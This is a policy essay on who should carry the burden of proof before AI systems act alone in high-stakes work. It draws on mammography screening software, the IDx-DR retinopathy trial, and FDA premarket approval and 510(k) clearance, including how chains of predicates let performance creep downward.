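# Who should bear the burden of proof before AI takes over high-stakes human tasks

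## What it means to carry the burden of proof

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to take over work in which a mistake can injure someone, in a few places with no person checking. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether a system is safe enough, usually on incomplete evidence. Whoever carries the burden of proof must produce that evidence, and loses the decision if it falls short. Proposals for AI differ on who should carry this burden. Some people would make developers prove safety before release. Others would accept a close match to an older product, let a system earn independence in stages as a trainee doctor does, or release it and monitor what happens.

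This question already arises in breast cancer screening. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained a CE mark for software that reports some screening mammograms as normal without a radiologist looking at them. Medical devices need this mark to be sold in the European Union. The software closes the cases it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist still reads each of the others. European programmes have every mammogram read twice, and Vara says around 97% turn out normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

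The main study behind the certificate, PRAIM, covered 463,094 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without. But as The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested AI as an aid to radiologists who still read the scans and chose for themselves when to use it. The study therefore doesn't show whether AI is as good as the radiologists it would replace, and the two groups of women may have differed from the start.

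A trial of a rival product comes closer. In *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) put the mammograms of 31,301 women through two procedures in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every case as usual. In the other, the AI closed low-risk cases without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under ordinary reading. It also called 14.8% more women back for further tests, and on that measure it failed the trial's test of being no worse than ordinary reading. The increase in cancers found is a net figure, so the AI could have closed a few cases that it should not have while radiologists with AI support found many extra tumours in the rest.

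So a screening programme considering Vara's software has a very large study of a different use and a good trial of a different product. If nobody knows whether the software matches the radiologists, the programme still has to decide whether to use it. In Europe, the certificate currently permits sale, but national guidelines govern use, and some still require a radiologist to read every mammogram.

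### Four questions in one phrase

People who argue about the burden of proof often mean different things by it. One question is who must produce the evidence. The developer has the model, the test data and usually the money, but also an obvious interest in a good result. A hospital or other institution that deploys the system sees how it performs on its own patients, though few hospitals could run a proper trial. A regulator can demand documents and has no product to sell, but testing everything itself would be slow and expensive. The affected person, such as a woman whose cancer the software missed, knows the least of the four. She carries the burden whenever a product goes on sale untested and she has to prove in court that it harmed her.

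Assigning the burden of proof does not settle how strong the evidence must be. A developer can test its software on stored images or, at greater expense, follow new patients. It can measure accuracy or whether patients end up healthier. Finding more cancers does not guarantee better health, since some tumours would never have caused trouble. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) searched public records on all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. It could link 34 to a registered trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death or serious illness. The search probably missed some trials because it relied partly on links in the FDA's own summaries, and the FDA sees files that the public does not. Still, even if ten times as many devices had outcome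 studies, that would be only about 2% of the total.

Someone also has to choose the comparator, the standard against which the system is judged. It could be two radiologists, one radiologist, an older program, or, in a region without radiologists, no reading at all. Software that does slightly worse than a pair of specialists in Berlin might be a large improvement elsewhere. Trials designed to show that a system is no worse than the comparator also need a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as a pass. If ordinary reading detects 6.3 cancers per 1,000 women, a 10% margin would allow about 63 fewer detected cancers for every 100,000 women screened.

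The last element is the evidentiary default, meaning what happens while the evidence is missing. The two simplest defaults are "not allowed until shown safe" and "allowed until shown harmful", but some systems mix them. Vara, for example, attaches a monitoring system to its software that returns a clinic to full human reading when certain signals leave set limits, so permission depends on those signals staying within the limits. The default hardly matters when strong evidence makes the right decision clear to everyone, but when errors are rare or hard to spot, the evidence can stay thin for years, and the default determines whether the AI is used during that time.

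### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator or hospital with incomplete evidence can approve a harmful AI system or block a good one. Stricter rules let fewer harmful systems through but block more good ones, and looser rules do the reverse. Only better evidence reduces both errors at once. NTIA's *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department agency's report on AI accountability, says that reviewing AI the way regulators review medical devices could reduce harm but could also slow or discourage development.

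Which of the two errors is easier to see depends on the default. If the trial result above holds everywhere, a programme that waits for more proof under "not allowed until shown safe" misses, on balance, about one cancer per 1,000 women that the AI procedure would have found. Nobody can identify these women, because their late diagnoses look like any other and no record ties them to software the programme never used. A harmful system approved under the same rule is easier to see, because there is a file showing the level of performance it was approved for and the official who signed the approval.

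Like the opposite default, "allowed until shown harmful" tends to hide the error it makes most often, which is leaving a harmful product in use. If the software finds one cancer fewer per 1,000 than radiologists would have, the women whose cancers were missed are just as hard to identify, and quite possibly nobody measured how well the clinic was doing beforehand. Wrongly withdrawing a product is easier to notice, because it already has customers and visibly saves work, so people complain within the week.

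Regulators may have an incentive to approve too much AI when its failures are hard to notice. The familiar complaint about drug regulators is the opposite, that they are too cautious because a harmful drug makes headlines and a delayed one does not. That complaint assumes that harm is as conspicuous as birth defects from a drug, but a slightly raised rate of missed tumours is much harder to notice.

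### Advising and acting alone

Vara distinguishes three generations of breast-imaging software in its announcement. The oldest marks a region for the radiologist to look at, and the next also rates how suspicious the finding is. Both assist the radiologist, who still reads the image. The newest reports the case in place of the radiologist.

Clinics can use the same program to advise radiologists or to decide cases without them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis, lists two studies of Transpara version 1.7.0. In an earlier study by Elías-Cabot, the program only displayed its scores to both radiologists. In the other, a simulation, it closed every case that scored 3 or below, a threshold the researchers had picked in advance to remove about half of all examinations. The trial of 31,301 women also used Transpara 1.7 and let it close cases, according to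 AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Evidence that the program gives good advice is weak evidence that it can work alone, because a radiologist may catch a mistake in its advice, but a mistake it makes alone stands until the patient falls ill or another examination finds it.

Regulators have started to treat this as a matter of degree. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on systems that produce text or other content. The paper changes no policy, but it proposes to grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), describes a scale of independence that runs from information that recommends nothing, through information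 that directs an action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The discussion paper also considers patients who use such tools directly. Applied Clinical Trials reports in *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that people without medical training may fail to recognise errors. A tool that advises someone who cannot judge the advice therefore comes close to one that acts on its own.

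### Failures that nobody notices

A hidden failure is an error or a decline in performance that users, makers and regulators do not notice in ordinary use. The simplest of its several forms is an error that nobody checks, such as a small tumour that software misses on a mammogram no person reads. The woman receives a letter saying that her result is normal. Her cancer may surface a year or two later, but someone would have to reopen the old image to learn that the software had missed it. A high overall accuracy rate can hide such errors. Fewer than one woman in 100 has a detectable cancer, so a program that labelled every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time.

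The same thing can happen with software that only advises. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an evaluation that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Staff see the alerts, including the false ones, but the software gives them no sign of the patients it misses.

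Averages can also conceal poor results in a subgroup. If software finds 90% of tumours in most patients but only 60% in a group that makes up a twentieth of the cases, its overall figure is still 88.5%, which is too high to prompt questions. Developers seldom publish results by subgroup. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, nine reported any subgroup analysis, three reported results by race or ethnicity, and none reported them by language. These counts show that the checks are missing, but not how often a subgroup fares worse.

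Performance can decline as conditions change, even if the software stays the same. Vara lists new imaging hardware, clinics with different workflows, and screening of new age groups as causes. It says its monitoring system tracks equipment changes, cancer detection and call-back rates at each site. That is more than most makers promise, but the small number of cancers at each site limits what any such system can detect. A site that screens 10,000 women a year might find 65 cancers. Chance alone will often move that number up or down by eight, so a real loss of six or seven would not stand out for some time.

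Finally, the human supervisor may stop checking the AI's work. Suppose a clinic keeps a radiologist to confirm the AI's normal results. She will correctly agree with it hundreds of times in a row, and after some months her agreement may mean very little. Psychologists call this automation bias. It is hard to detect from records because a careful confirmation and a reflexive click leave the same entry. A clinic can therefore satisfy a human oversight rule on paper while the AI is, in effect, acting alone.

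### US device law in outline

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from American medical devices. In 1976 Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which gave the FDA power to review devices before sale and sorted them into three classes: low risk (Class I), moderate risk (Class II) and high risk (Class III). AI devices have mostly fallen into Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

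Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), which requires the maker to show, with clinical evidence, that the device is safe and effective before selling it. Most Class II devices instead use 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. A new kind of device that has low or moderate risk and no predicate can use the De Novo pathway, and can then serve as a predicate for later products.

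Recalls and adverse-event reports are the two kinds of record that matter after a device is sold. A recall is a maker's correction or removal of a device that breaks the rules or may cause harm. It can be as minor as a software patch, and the term here does not mean calling a patient back for tests. An adverse-event report states that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or injury, or that it malfunctioned. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE.

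Medical devices are useful evidence because so many AI products have passed through the same FDA system and left public records, both at authorisation and after sale. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices on the FDA's list in September 2026: 1,553 with 510(k) clearance, 40 through De Novo and 21 with premarket approval. No other high-stakes use of AI offers a comparable set of cases in which someone applied a known standard of proof and outsiders could look up what followed.

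The FDA's list of devices is lopsided, though. IntuitionLabs reports that the agency compiles it from AI-related terms in public summaries and calls it "not a comprehensive resource". Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the entries. Because 96% of the devices went through a single pathway, any comparison between pathways rests on a few dozen products. Mesko found that, as of September, the FDA had authorised no devices that use generative AI.

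## The view that developers must prove safety before release

A mass poisoning led the United States to start requiring drug makers to prove safety before sale. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical found in antifreeze, and sold the mixture without checking whether it was toxic. More than a hundred people died, most of them children, and the next year Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs before sale. Americans were luckier with thalidomide, a sedative that a company applied to sell in the US in 1960. The FDA held the application back for a year because the company's claims did not match even the animal tests, and during that year doctors learned that the drug caused severe birth defects.

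In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, retells both stories to argue that software needs the same treatment. He proposes a federal agency that would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before sale. The developer would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that adequate measures would prevent harmful misuse. Most software would not need review. For a self-driving car, Tutt suggests a possible standard of fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for ordinary traffic in 2012, shown with 95% confidence.

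Tutt expects an algorithmic disaster to prompt a law if there is no such agency, and would prefer to pass the law before the disaster happens. But if the harm is a few extra missed tumours, it might never cause the kind of scandal that usually leads to a new rule. The case for acting early is therefore stronger for hidden failures than the history of drug regulation suggests.

Others have since made similar arguments. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), from a British research body, draws on interviews with 20 experts and recommends approval before release for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) does not endorse a new agency, but says that the most powerful point at which to regulate may be before sale. In October 2026 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called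 for an approval system modelled on the FDA, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that a drug company must convince the FDA before it sells anything, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least as much.

### Why the developer should carry the burden

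The first argument for this view is that developers can establish whether their software is safe more cheaply than their customers can. A developer knows what data went into the software, which cases caused trouble in testing and what changed between versions. It can run one good trial and give the result to every customer, whereas 300 hospitals testing the software separately would pay for much the same work 300 times. A former chief counsel of the FDA told the Ada Lovelace Institute that companies have an interest in educating the agency about their technology, since "the burden is on the industry to demonstrate the safety and effectiveness".

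A company that can test its product cheaply may still have no financial reason to do so. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million from a product. A proper trial would cost $5 million, and the company thinks there is a one-in-five chance of a bad result, which would cut earnings to $20 million through repairs and lost customers. If testing is optional, the company expects to make $50 million without the trial and an average of $39 million with it. Testing pays only if a good result would bring in about $14 million of extra sales, which is unlikely when buyers struggle to tell a strong study from a weak one. If the product instead can't be sold without a successful trial, the company makes an average of $35 million by running one and nothing by skipping it.

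These figures are invented, but they illustrate why hidden failures are a special problem. A company whose product fails conspicuously will lose customers anyway, so it has some reason to look for the failure before release. If nobody would notice the failure, the company profits by not looking for it. Tutt similarly expects lawsuits and reputational damage to work too slowly against algorithms that cause "small but severe long-term harms" or make grave errors very rarely.

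Requiring proof of safety before release can produce evidence that wouldn't otherwise exist. The AI Now Institute credits the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski with observing that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them. It contrasts clinical trials with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour from an AI system. The company usually decides how to run red-teaming and what counts as a problem, and the exercise doesn't show whether the product does its job.

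Abulibdeh and colleagues found few trials among AI devices, which fits this account, since most of the devices took a route that seldom requires one. Ashoo (2026), in *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested*, adds from the same study that only 12 of the 1,357 had an associated peer-reviewed publication. Companies seem to produce little evidence beyond what regulators require. However, some of the devices may have been too simple to need a trial, so the count can't show how many useful studies stricter requirements would have added.

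The rest of the argument is about consent. AI Now distinguishes the "user" of an AI system, such as the hospital that buys it, from the people it is used on. The hospital reads the contract and can refuse it, but a patient often doesn't know the software exists. If the hospital installs a system of unknown accuracy, its patients are in effect taking part in an experiment they haven't consented to, and often nobody records the results.

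This argument is partly persuasive, but patients don't consent to a tired radiologist's error rate either. Telling patients about the software and letting them decline it could also address the complaint. The better argument for requiring proof before release is that a trial, unlike ordinary use, has to determine whether the system is safe. Some people must be the first to encounter any new system. In a trial, they agree to it, an ethics board has reviewed the plan, and someone checks whether the software's conclusions are correct.

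Whether a compulsory test can hold back a release depends on what happens by default when evidence is missing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines an OpenAI plan under which a US government centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate powerful models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead, so missing evidence would count in the developer's favour. A blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, ARI (2026), would instead require developers' published safety frameworks to meet federal minimum standards, but approving a framework is different from approving a product on evidence about that product.

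### How premarket approval works

The premarket approval (PMA) process for the riskiest medical devices is the most complete working example of requiring developers to prove safety before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute illustrates the process with a hypothetical product, software that finds a vein and guides a robotic arm to draw blood. Its account is simplified and mixes in some rules for drugs.

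The maker starts with laboratory tests and usually asks the FDA early what evidence the agency will want. If a study could seriously harm participants, the maker needs the agency's permission, called an investigational device exemption, to run it. An ethics board must also approve the plan, or protocol, and participants normally give informed consent. The protocol sets out in advance who may take part, what the researchers will measure and what result will count as success. Otherwise the company could choose its measure afterwards, and it would nearly always find one on which its product did well. In the Institute's example, the company plans to test the blood-drawing software on 50 patients at each of 15 sites, and aims to show 98% accuracy and shorter waits.

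The maker then runs the pivotal trial, the main study that will decide whether the application succeeds. It submits the results along with its laboratory data, manufacturing details and proposed labelling. FDA staff review the file, and for a novel device they may ask a panel of outside experts for advice. Inspectors can visit the factory and check the trial records against the submission.

The legal standard for medical devices is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which falls well short of proof that nothing will go wrong. A device counts as safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as directed, and as effective if it gives a meaningful benefit to a significant portion of the patients it is for. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against approval for AI models, argues that requiring a model to be "proven safe"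 sounds comforting only until one asks what safety would involve. Regulators can answer that question for a device with a stated purpose and a known group of patients, but it is much harder to answer for a model that people use for all kinds of tasks. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, who study this kind of regulation, have raised similar doubts about frontier models.

Approval usually comes with conditions. The FDA can restrict who uses the device, order further studies after sale and require regular reports. If the maker later wants to change something that affects safety or effectiveness, it generally has to file a supplement to the original application, sometimes with new clinical data. It can also get certain changes approved in advance by describing them in a predetermined change control plan. But once the product is on sale, part of the burden moves to the regulator, because the FDA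 has to make a case and offer a hearing to withdraw an approval against the maker's wishes.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can cause diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can eventually lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. The company IDx built software called IDx-DR that analyzes photographs of the retina in an ordinary doctor's office and determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a specialist looking at the photographs first. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company tested it.

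Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices in the US enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no eye symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. IDx paid for the trial, and the researchers designed it with input from the FDA on the endpoints and statistics. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and denied the company access to the software and the results until it ended. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a cross-sectional scan of the same eyes, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's output.

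The software had to detect "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which a patient should see a specialist. Sensitivity is the share of people with that level of disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it clears. To succeed, the trial had to rule out sensitivity and specificity as low as the values in the second column below.

| Measure | Value to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
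|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The software passed the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues say that it exceeded the 85% target for sensitivity. The estimate did, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial gives good evidence that sensitivity is above 75% and much weaker evidence that it is above 85%.

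The raw counts are more useful for thinking about hidden failures. The main analysis covered 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The software flagged 173 of them and missed 25. It cleared 581 people, so about one "clear" result in 23 was wrong. The trial recruited extra people with poor blood sugar control, so the proportion would differ in an ordinary clinic. In everyday use, those 25 people would have gone home reassured, and nobody would have known about the errors. The researchers could count them only because experts had examined every eye separately. Most of the missed cases were less advanced. Judged by the photographs, the software caught 37 of the 38 people whose sight was under threat.

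The main analysis excluded another 73 people who had completed the procedures. Forty of them lacked a complete expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, which would still have passed. The software rejected the other 33 people's photographs as too poor to read, and ten of those people had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower sensitivity to about 83%. That seems too harsh, because when the software rejects a photograph, the clinic at least knows that it has no answer.

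An almost identical version had scored 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. A regulator that accepted that figure would have expected the software to miss 3 in every 100 diseased patients, but in the trial it missed about 13. Some of the difference arose because the trial judged the software against a stricter standard, set by experts who could see more of the retina than the software could. Some probably came from less skilled photography and a less selected group of patients.

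The trial did not follow patients to see whether fewer went blind, or whether the people flagged visited a specialist. It used one model of camera and excluded people with blurred vision or earlier retinal treatment, and the main analysis included only 12 Asian participants. The researchers found no significant effect of race, sex or age on sensitivity, but with 198 diseased patients in total, they could easily have missed a moderate one. The trial also had no comparison group of doctors. The paper cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly reached a sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same grading scale, compared with the software's 87%, but those doctors examined different patients. The software also looks only for retinopathy. It did not flag six of the eleven participants with an enlarged optic disc cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma and which an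 eye specialist might have noticed while looking for retinopathy.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* records that the authorisation came through the De Novo pathway, not premarket approval. A regulator can therefore ask for a prospective trial with preset thresholds even on a moderate-risk pathway such as De Novo. Later makers of similar software have also run trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a rival, AEYE-DS, with over 1,200 patients.

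### A trial is a snapshot

Critics of premarket approval point out that a trial tests one version of a product, at certain sites, in a certain year. The IDx-DR result, for example, comes from a locked program used with a particular camera at ten American practices. Software and the clinics that use it change much faster than drugs do. Even a large trial provides little information about very rare errors.

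One reply is to test again when something important changes. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, later paired a new version of the software with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, it tested the combination in a new prospective trial at eight primary care sites between March and November 2023. That is reassuring about a new camera, but nobody could spend nine months testing every software update. A regulator has to decide which changes require a new trial, and could let a harmful change through without one because it looks minor.

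Regulators can also approve a system for limited uses. Tutt suggests conditional approval, which might allow a self-driving system only on motorways, with legal penalties for using it elsewhere. The equivalent for IDx-DR would be to permit its use only with the camera and the kind of patient in the trial. This keeps approved use close to what was tested, provided that somebody checks whether clinics respect the limits.

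Time-limited approval goes further by requiring the developer to show fresh evidence of performance to renew its permission after, say, two years. The EU already does something similar for certain medicines, which it authorises for a year at a time while the company completes its studies. If the evidence doesn't arrive, the permission lapses, so the developer still carries the burden of proof after release. Under an ordinary approval, the product stays on sale until the regulator builds a case against it. Time limits therefore suit hidden failures well, because a slow decline in accuracy would seldom give the regulator grounds for a case.

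An expiry date works only if the regulator is willing to enforce it. After two years, a clinic may have let its human readers go, so refusing renewal would leave patients with no screening. The evidence for renewal would also have to include some cases that experts had checked independently, as in the original trial, because complaints and sales figures would not reveal the patients the system had missed. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (Price, 2017) favours a more collaborative arrangement, in which developers disclose information about their algorithms, and hospitals and insurers help to evaluate them in use. In *Regulating Medical AI Like Learner Drivers* (September 2026), Yesil interprets new British recommendations as an admission that medical AI is never really finished.

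### Who can afford the gate

The other common objection is that gates favour large firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which can leave a market to a few big companies, and AI Now concedes that the FDA's requirements have hindered competition. Large firms may also influence the gate. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicants fund 65% of the FDA's work, and describes how the agency negotiates those fees with the industry and reports back on how it spent them. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, fears instead that the government could use approval of AI to punish companies it dislikes.

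Cost is a more serious objection for some trials than for others. Drug trials are expensive partly because researchers must follow patients for months or years. The IDx-DR trial needed photographs, a scan and expert readers, and it enrolled all its participants in seven months. A company much smaller than Google could pay for that. A study of whether the software prevents blindness would be far larger and slower, so the objection is stronger when developers must prove that their software improves health than when they must prove that it is accurate.

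The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests lighter requirements for smaller companies with fewer users, along with help in meeting the rules. It makes sense to consider the number of users, since it limits how many people a bad product can hurt before anybody finds out. Company size is a poor reason for lighter requirements, because an undetected disease harms a patient just as much when the software came from a start-up, and a small company can gain many users in a year. The Institute also suggests a streamlined pathway, which in American device law usually means 510(k) clearance.

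## The view that matching an earlier product is enough

A company seeking 510(k) clearance has less to prove than one seeking premarket approval. It only has to compare its product with an earlier one, called a predicate, and doesn't have to establish from scratch that either is safe. On both routes, the company can't sell its product until the FDA agrees.

The best argument for accepting such a comparison is that experience with one product is evidence about the next. Surgeons have used scalpels for centuries, and they would learn very little from a trial of a slightly different handle. The same can be true of software. If a hundred hospitals have spent ten years using a program that measures the heart's chambers, and a competitor's program gives the same measurements on the same scans, most of what people have learned about the first should apply to the second.

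Repeating trials for small changes would also be expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016) describes 510(k) clearance as much cheaper and quicker than premarket approval. About a third of devices entering the US market came through 510(k) and only 1% through premarket approval, according to *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA requested from the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body. If all the 510(k) devices needed premarket approval, the FDA would receive roughly thirty times as many applications for it. Delay can also harm patients. If an update raised a program's sensitivity from 87% to 90% and 10,000 people with the disease used it each year, a seven-month trial before release would mean about 175 more missed cases.

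Defenders can also point out that most cleared devices are never recalled. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports on a review of 903 AI devices, nearly all cleared through 510(k), of which makers had recalled 43, or 4.8%. That figure is less reassuring for software whose errors nobody notices. *Stifling Medical Device Innovation*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that many 510(k) products already face requirements close to those for premarket approval, and that most critics misunderstand the process.

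### How a company gets clearance

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) shows the process as a flowchart. A company might, for example, have software that marks possible lung nodules on CT scans.

The company first chooses a predicate, the product its own will be compared with, and has no obligation to choose the best one available. It can pick almost any product that is legally on the market without premarket approval, including one that itself came through 510(k). It may cite several, but it can't take the intended use from one product and the technology from another with a different use. A product is ineligible if the FDA has ordered it off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded, but one that its maker withdrew voluntarily can still serve, as UCSF (2013) noted in an article on hip implants.

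The FDA then checks that the two products have the same intended use, or general purpose. The exact disease or patient group can differ, provided the difference doesn't raise a safety question that the FDA can't answer by comparison with the predicate. For example, a surgical tool cleared for destroying heart tissue would need premarket approval before its maker could sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. That treatment requires long lines of scar tissue and carries extra risks, and showing that the tool destroys tissue doesn't prove that it improves the patient's heartbeat. The FDA's 2014 list of other changes that need close attention includes moves from diagnosis to screening and from hospital to home. It doesn't include a move from advising a doctor to acting without one, although the FDA did send IDx-DR through the more demanding De Novo pathway.

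The FDA next compares the product's technology with the earlier product's. If the technology is the same, the product is equivalent. Otherwise, the FDA asks whether the difference raises "different questions of safety and effectiveness". Replacing a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser does, because someone has to find out how the heat affects the embryo. If our nodule company had replaced hand-written rules with a neural network, the FDA could reasonably decide that the question is still how many nodules the software finds and how many false marks it makes. The agency rarely refuses a product at this stage.

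Finally, the FDA decides what data it needs and whether the results are good enough. By law it must ask for the least burdensome evidence needed to show equivalence. It begins with the product's description, then considers laboratory tests, then animal studies, and asks for clinical data only if those are inadequate. In 2014 its main device office requested clinical data for fewer than 10% of submissions. Software that changes how a device analyses a patient's anatomy may need testing on patients.

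If the company succeeds, its product joins the predicate's regulatory class and can become a predicate itself. If the data are too weak, the company can reapply with better data. If the product has a new intended use or raises different questions, it falls into Class III by default, and the company must seek premarket approval or, for a lower-risk product, De Novo authorisation.

### What clearance proves

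A clearance shows that the new product is about as safe and effective as the predicate, for the same purpose, on the measures the FDA accepted. It doesn't show that the predicate works, that patients do better with either product than without it, or that the new product matches the best one on sale. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a November 2026 review of AI that analyses deposits in the heart's arteries, also notes that clearance doesn't show that competing products give comparable results or that any of them benefits patients.

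The FDA replies that it relies partly on its earlier finding of reasonable assurance that the predicate was safe and effective. The Institute of Medicine looked into those findings and found that when the FDA sorted existing devices into classes after 1976, expert panels considered the risks of each type of device and didn't evaluate individual products. Many later products were cleared by comparison with those devices, or with others cleared the same way. The institute's committee concluded that 510(k) clearance generally doesn't determine whether a device is safe or effective, and can't while the standard is equivalence to any previously cleared device. The US Supreme Court has read the law in much the same way.

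The committee recommended replacing 510(k) for moderate-risk devices once the FDA had gathered enough information to design something better. It said it did not believe unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, and that long use of the older products gave some confidence in them. But it also found the data on devices after sale too poor to be a useful guide to their safety, so it had little basis for judging whether the devices had done much harm or little.

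The FDA kept the 510(k) pathway. In December 2011 it issued draft guidance on equivalence. According to FDAnews' *FDA Devises Flow Chart to Guide 510(k) Evaluations* (2011), the draft appeared to settle concerns about the pathway's future. The final version in 2014 clarified how reviewers should make decisions, and the agency said it did not intend to change policy significantly.

A regulator can strengthen an equivalence test by also requiring new products to meet fixed minimum requirements. The FDA, for example, can set special controls for a type of device, such as a performance standard or a requirement for clinical data, which every later product of that type must meet. In 2011, however, the Institute of Medicine found that the FDA had set no such controls for the vast majority of Class II device types.

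### How chains of predicates lose information

Without a fixed minimum, small losses can add up. Suppose a trial shows that a program has 90% sensitivity, and the regulator treats a successor as equivalent if its sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points lower. If the regulator compares each new product with the one before it, sensitivity could fall to 80% after five successors.

| Product | Sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 people with the disease | Loss against predicate | Loss against original |
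|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 100 | – | – |
| Generation 1 | 88% | 120 | 2 points | 2 points |
| Generation 2 | 86% | 140 | 2 points | 4 points |
| Generation 3 | 84% | 160 | 2 points | 6 points |
| Generation 4 | 82% | 180 | 2 points | 8 points |
| Generation 5 | 80% | 200 | 2 points | 10 points |

In this example, every product passes, but the last misses twice as many patients as the first. The FDA has no general rule allowing a 2-point drop, and real products wouldn't all lose the maximum, since most developers are trying to improve their software. The decline is more plausible if each product trades a little sensitivity for fewer false alarms. Users may then experience every new version as an improvement, because they see the false alarms but not the missed patients.

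Statisticians call this gradual loss "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in simulations of medical software that its developer keeps updating. One simple rule compares each update with the current version, as in the table. Another compares each update with the original, which would stop the decline in the example above at 88%. But if the software had improved to 95%, an update that took it back down to 88% could still pass under this second rule.

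Bio-creep occurred regularly in the simulations under simple rules of this kind. Chance contributes, because a developer who submits enough updates will eventually get a bad one approved. Feng and colleagues also designed two stricter policies that limit how often bad updates are approved across the whole series. These policies controlled bio-creep while still approving most of the helpful updates. But the simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same and that new data represented it accurately, and a regulator could rarely count on either.

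Even detecting a 2-point loss in sensitivity is hard. If true sensitivity is 90% and each program is tested on a separate group, a company would need about 3,500 people with the disease in each group to rule out such a loss reliably. The IDx-DR trial had 198 people with the disease. Testing both programs on the same images would require fewer people, but a company may not have access to a rival's software and might have to compare its own results with figures the rival published from different patients.

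Chains also make it hard to find out what anyone originally tested. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A mesh usually cited only one predicate, but the median mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one had 165. The trail ended in 128 places because the public summary was missing or didn't name the predicate.

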